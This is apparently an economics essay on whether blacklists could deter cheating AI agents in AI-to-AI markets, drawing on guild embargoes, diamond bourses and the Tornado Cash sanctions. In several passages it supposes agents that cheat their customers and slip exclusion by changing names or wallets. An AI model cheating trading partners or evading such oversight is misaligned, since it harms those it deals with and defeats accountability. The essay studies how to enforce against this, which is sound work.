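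*Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds arose because they let rulers make a believable promise to protect foreign traders. A ruler who broke the promise would face an embargo by the whole guild. On this account, the guild also had to make its own members comply, because otherwise they could have profited from breaking an embargo, which would have made the threat useless.

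The Hansa, an association of north German merchants and towns, used this power when it embargoed Flanders in 1358. It threatened to permanently expel any member town or merchant that broke the embargo. The Flemish city of Bruges and its allies came to terms two years later. The threat of expulsion enforced the embargo only as long as membership was worth more than the profits from trading with Flanders.

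Economists disagree about whether guilds needed this second threat. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue that guilds had to restrict their membership but did not have to punish members for breaking an embargo. In the model in their later paper, *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018), merchants demand compensation from a ruler who has violated their rights, and these demands give each merchant a reason of their own to keep to the boycott. Harbord's version of the Maghribi model similarly relies on compensation.

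If Greif, Milgrom and Weingast are right, whoever keeps a blacklist of AI agents would have to find and punish traders who ignored it. Von der Fehr and Harbord's result suggests it might be enough to keep an agent on the list until it had repaid its victim. But their result concerns rulers who want merchants to come back, and an agent with plenty of AI customers might have little reason to get off the list.

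Exclusion can still deter cheating when one member keeps trading with the excluded agent. In the running example, if only one supplier of computing still serves the agent and charges it 5 extra per period, the agent keeps 3 of the 8 it earns from AI traders, which is low enough to deter cheating. If a second supplier also serves it, competition may push the extra charge below 3.56, the minimum needed to deter cheating.

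The premium also tempts suppliers to sell to the excluded party. If a supplier could earn an extra 5 per period this way but would lose 90 in future income if its own customers found out, it should refuse only if the risk of discovery is above about 5.6 percent per period. The better the other suppliers comply, the more the last one can charge, and the more closely the group has to watch it.

Coalitions can lose this discipline. *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League* (Works in Progress, 2025) describes how members began to defect after technology changed, until the League collapsed. A port was easy to watch because ships and cargoes were visible and the ruler could not move. But an AI agent can change its name and pay from a new wallet, so a supplier that serves it may be harder to catch, or may not know whom it is serving.

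### Diamond dealers and the loss of trust

The diamond trade is a closer parallel, because its members exclude individual traders who break their word. Dealers belong to bourses, clubs that run trading floors and settle disputes by arbitration. A bourse could suspend or expel a member who failed to honour an agreement. Hajikhameneh and Rubin draw on 1992 research by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, who found that news of arbitration decisions quickly reached every bourse in a worldwide federation. A disgraced dealer therefore could not simply move to a bourse that had never heard of him. People might keep a similar shared blacklist for AI agents.

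The bourses also benefited from social ties among dealers. Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and many dealers knew one another outside it. A dealer who cheated could lose the respect of his family and neighbours as well as his income. Work elsewhere would not make up for the lost respect, so exclusion might deter him even if w were high. An AI agent has no such ties, although its deployer may.

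Twenty-five years after Bernstein's study, another legal scholar, Barak Richman, published *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017). According to Hajikhameneh and Rubin, the article shows that trust among diamond merchants had recently eroded, which limited how much business they could do on reputation alone.

By then, dealers could get rough diamonds from more suppliers. For much of the twentieth century, the mining company De Beers had sold most of the world's rough diamonds and chosen which dealers could buy from it, but its control had weakened. This change may have made life easier for an expelled dealer and so raised w.

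But trust could have eroded for other reasons. Lower profits inside the trade would reduce v, which weakens the threat of expulsion just as much. Newcomers from outside the old community might be harder to check on, or less worried about its disapproval. The decline of trust among diamond dealers shows that a long-established system of exclusion can weaken, but it is poor evidence that better alternatives weakened this one.

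### Sanctions on a program without an operator

In August 2022, the United States government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many users. Each user can later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes it hard to connect the withdrawal with the deposit. Its developers had given up the power to change or stop the main programs, so no operator could shut them down. The Treasury accused criminals, including North Korean hackers, of using it to launder stolen money, and the sanctions prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

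Large companies complied quickly. Circle froze the USDC held at the listed addresses. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply but did not stop, and some of the lost volume returned while the sanctions were in force.

Compliance was more mixed among the people and firms that keep Ethereum running. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and a different participant takes charge of each block. After the sanctions, some participants left out Tornado Cash transactions, while others kept including them. A user needed only one willing participant. If 80 percent had refused, and the order of participants were random, a transaction would have waited five blocks on average, or about a minute. That delay would have been a nuisance, whereas the same refusal rate would ruin a trader who could approach only one customer a day.

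The sanctions also made the service less private for those who kept using it. A pool hides each user among all the others, so it offered less privacy when fear of prosecution kept some people from depositing money. An AI-to-AI market could likewise become less useful to an excluded agent if legal risk kept honest agents out, because the excluded agent would have fewer trading partners.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by blocking the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could change, because those programs were not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

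The ruling would do little for most AI agents, because their deployers own property that a government can block. It might matter more for an agent that ran without an owner. But that agent would still depend on hosts and payment companies, whatever a court decided about its code, whereas the programs behind Tornado Cash needed only Ethereum to keep running.

Tornado Cash also differs from an ordinary cheat because the state, rather than dissatisfied customers, excluded it. Anyone who ignored the exclusion risked prosecution. Traders who ignored a private blacklist of AI agents would usually risk losing only some of their business.

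### How the cases compare

These experiments and cases differ in how good the alternative was, what members could gain by ignoring the exclusion, and whether those who used the alternative could trust one another.

| Case | Quality of the alternative | Reward for breaking ranks | Trust among those using the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reputations in the laboratory | Good, because some principals ignored the warning | Usually a loss | Not tested |
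| Expulsion in the laboratory | About a fifth of a member's income | None, because private deals were impossible | Very little |
| Groups with and without sanctions | Slightly more than no cooperation at all | Not applicable, since nobody was excluded | Very little |
| Embargoes on rulers | Trade with outsiders and disloyal members | High, and higher when others complied | Doubtful, since the ruler had already broken faith |
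| Diamond bourses | Unknown, but perhaps improving | A deal with a dealer others refused | Unknown |
| Tornado Cash | Reduced use, mainly by people willing to take the legal risk | Ordinary transaction fees | Hardly needed, because the program released the money |

The expulsion experiment produced the strongest deterrence, and its first two columns both favoured the group. The threat worked so well that groups expelled few people, and those few could not form a useful group of their own. An AI-to-AI market would be different because honest agents would also use it for ordinary business, so an excluded agent could find partners there even if very few others had been excluded.

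A high reward for trading with an excluded agent threatens exclusion mainly when many members can earn it. A guild could watch its merchants, and a sole supplier that dealt with an excluded agent would keep much of the agent's income for itself. If thousands of AI traders competed for the agent's work, each might gain little by dealing with it, but together they could restore most of what it had lost.

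The last column suggests where an AI market might differ most from the laboratory groups. The students earned little without sanctions because each could take advantage of the others. Tornado Cash avoided most of this problem because users did not have to rely on one another to get their money back. AI agents could get similar protection from a program that held a buyer's payment until the work passed a test. This would suit data in a fixed format or code with clear requirements. For advice, research and other work whose faults appear only later, the buyer would still have to trust the seller, and an agent known for cheating would have more trouble finding work.
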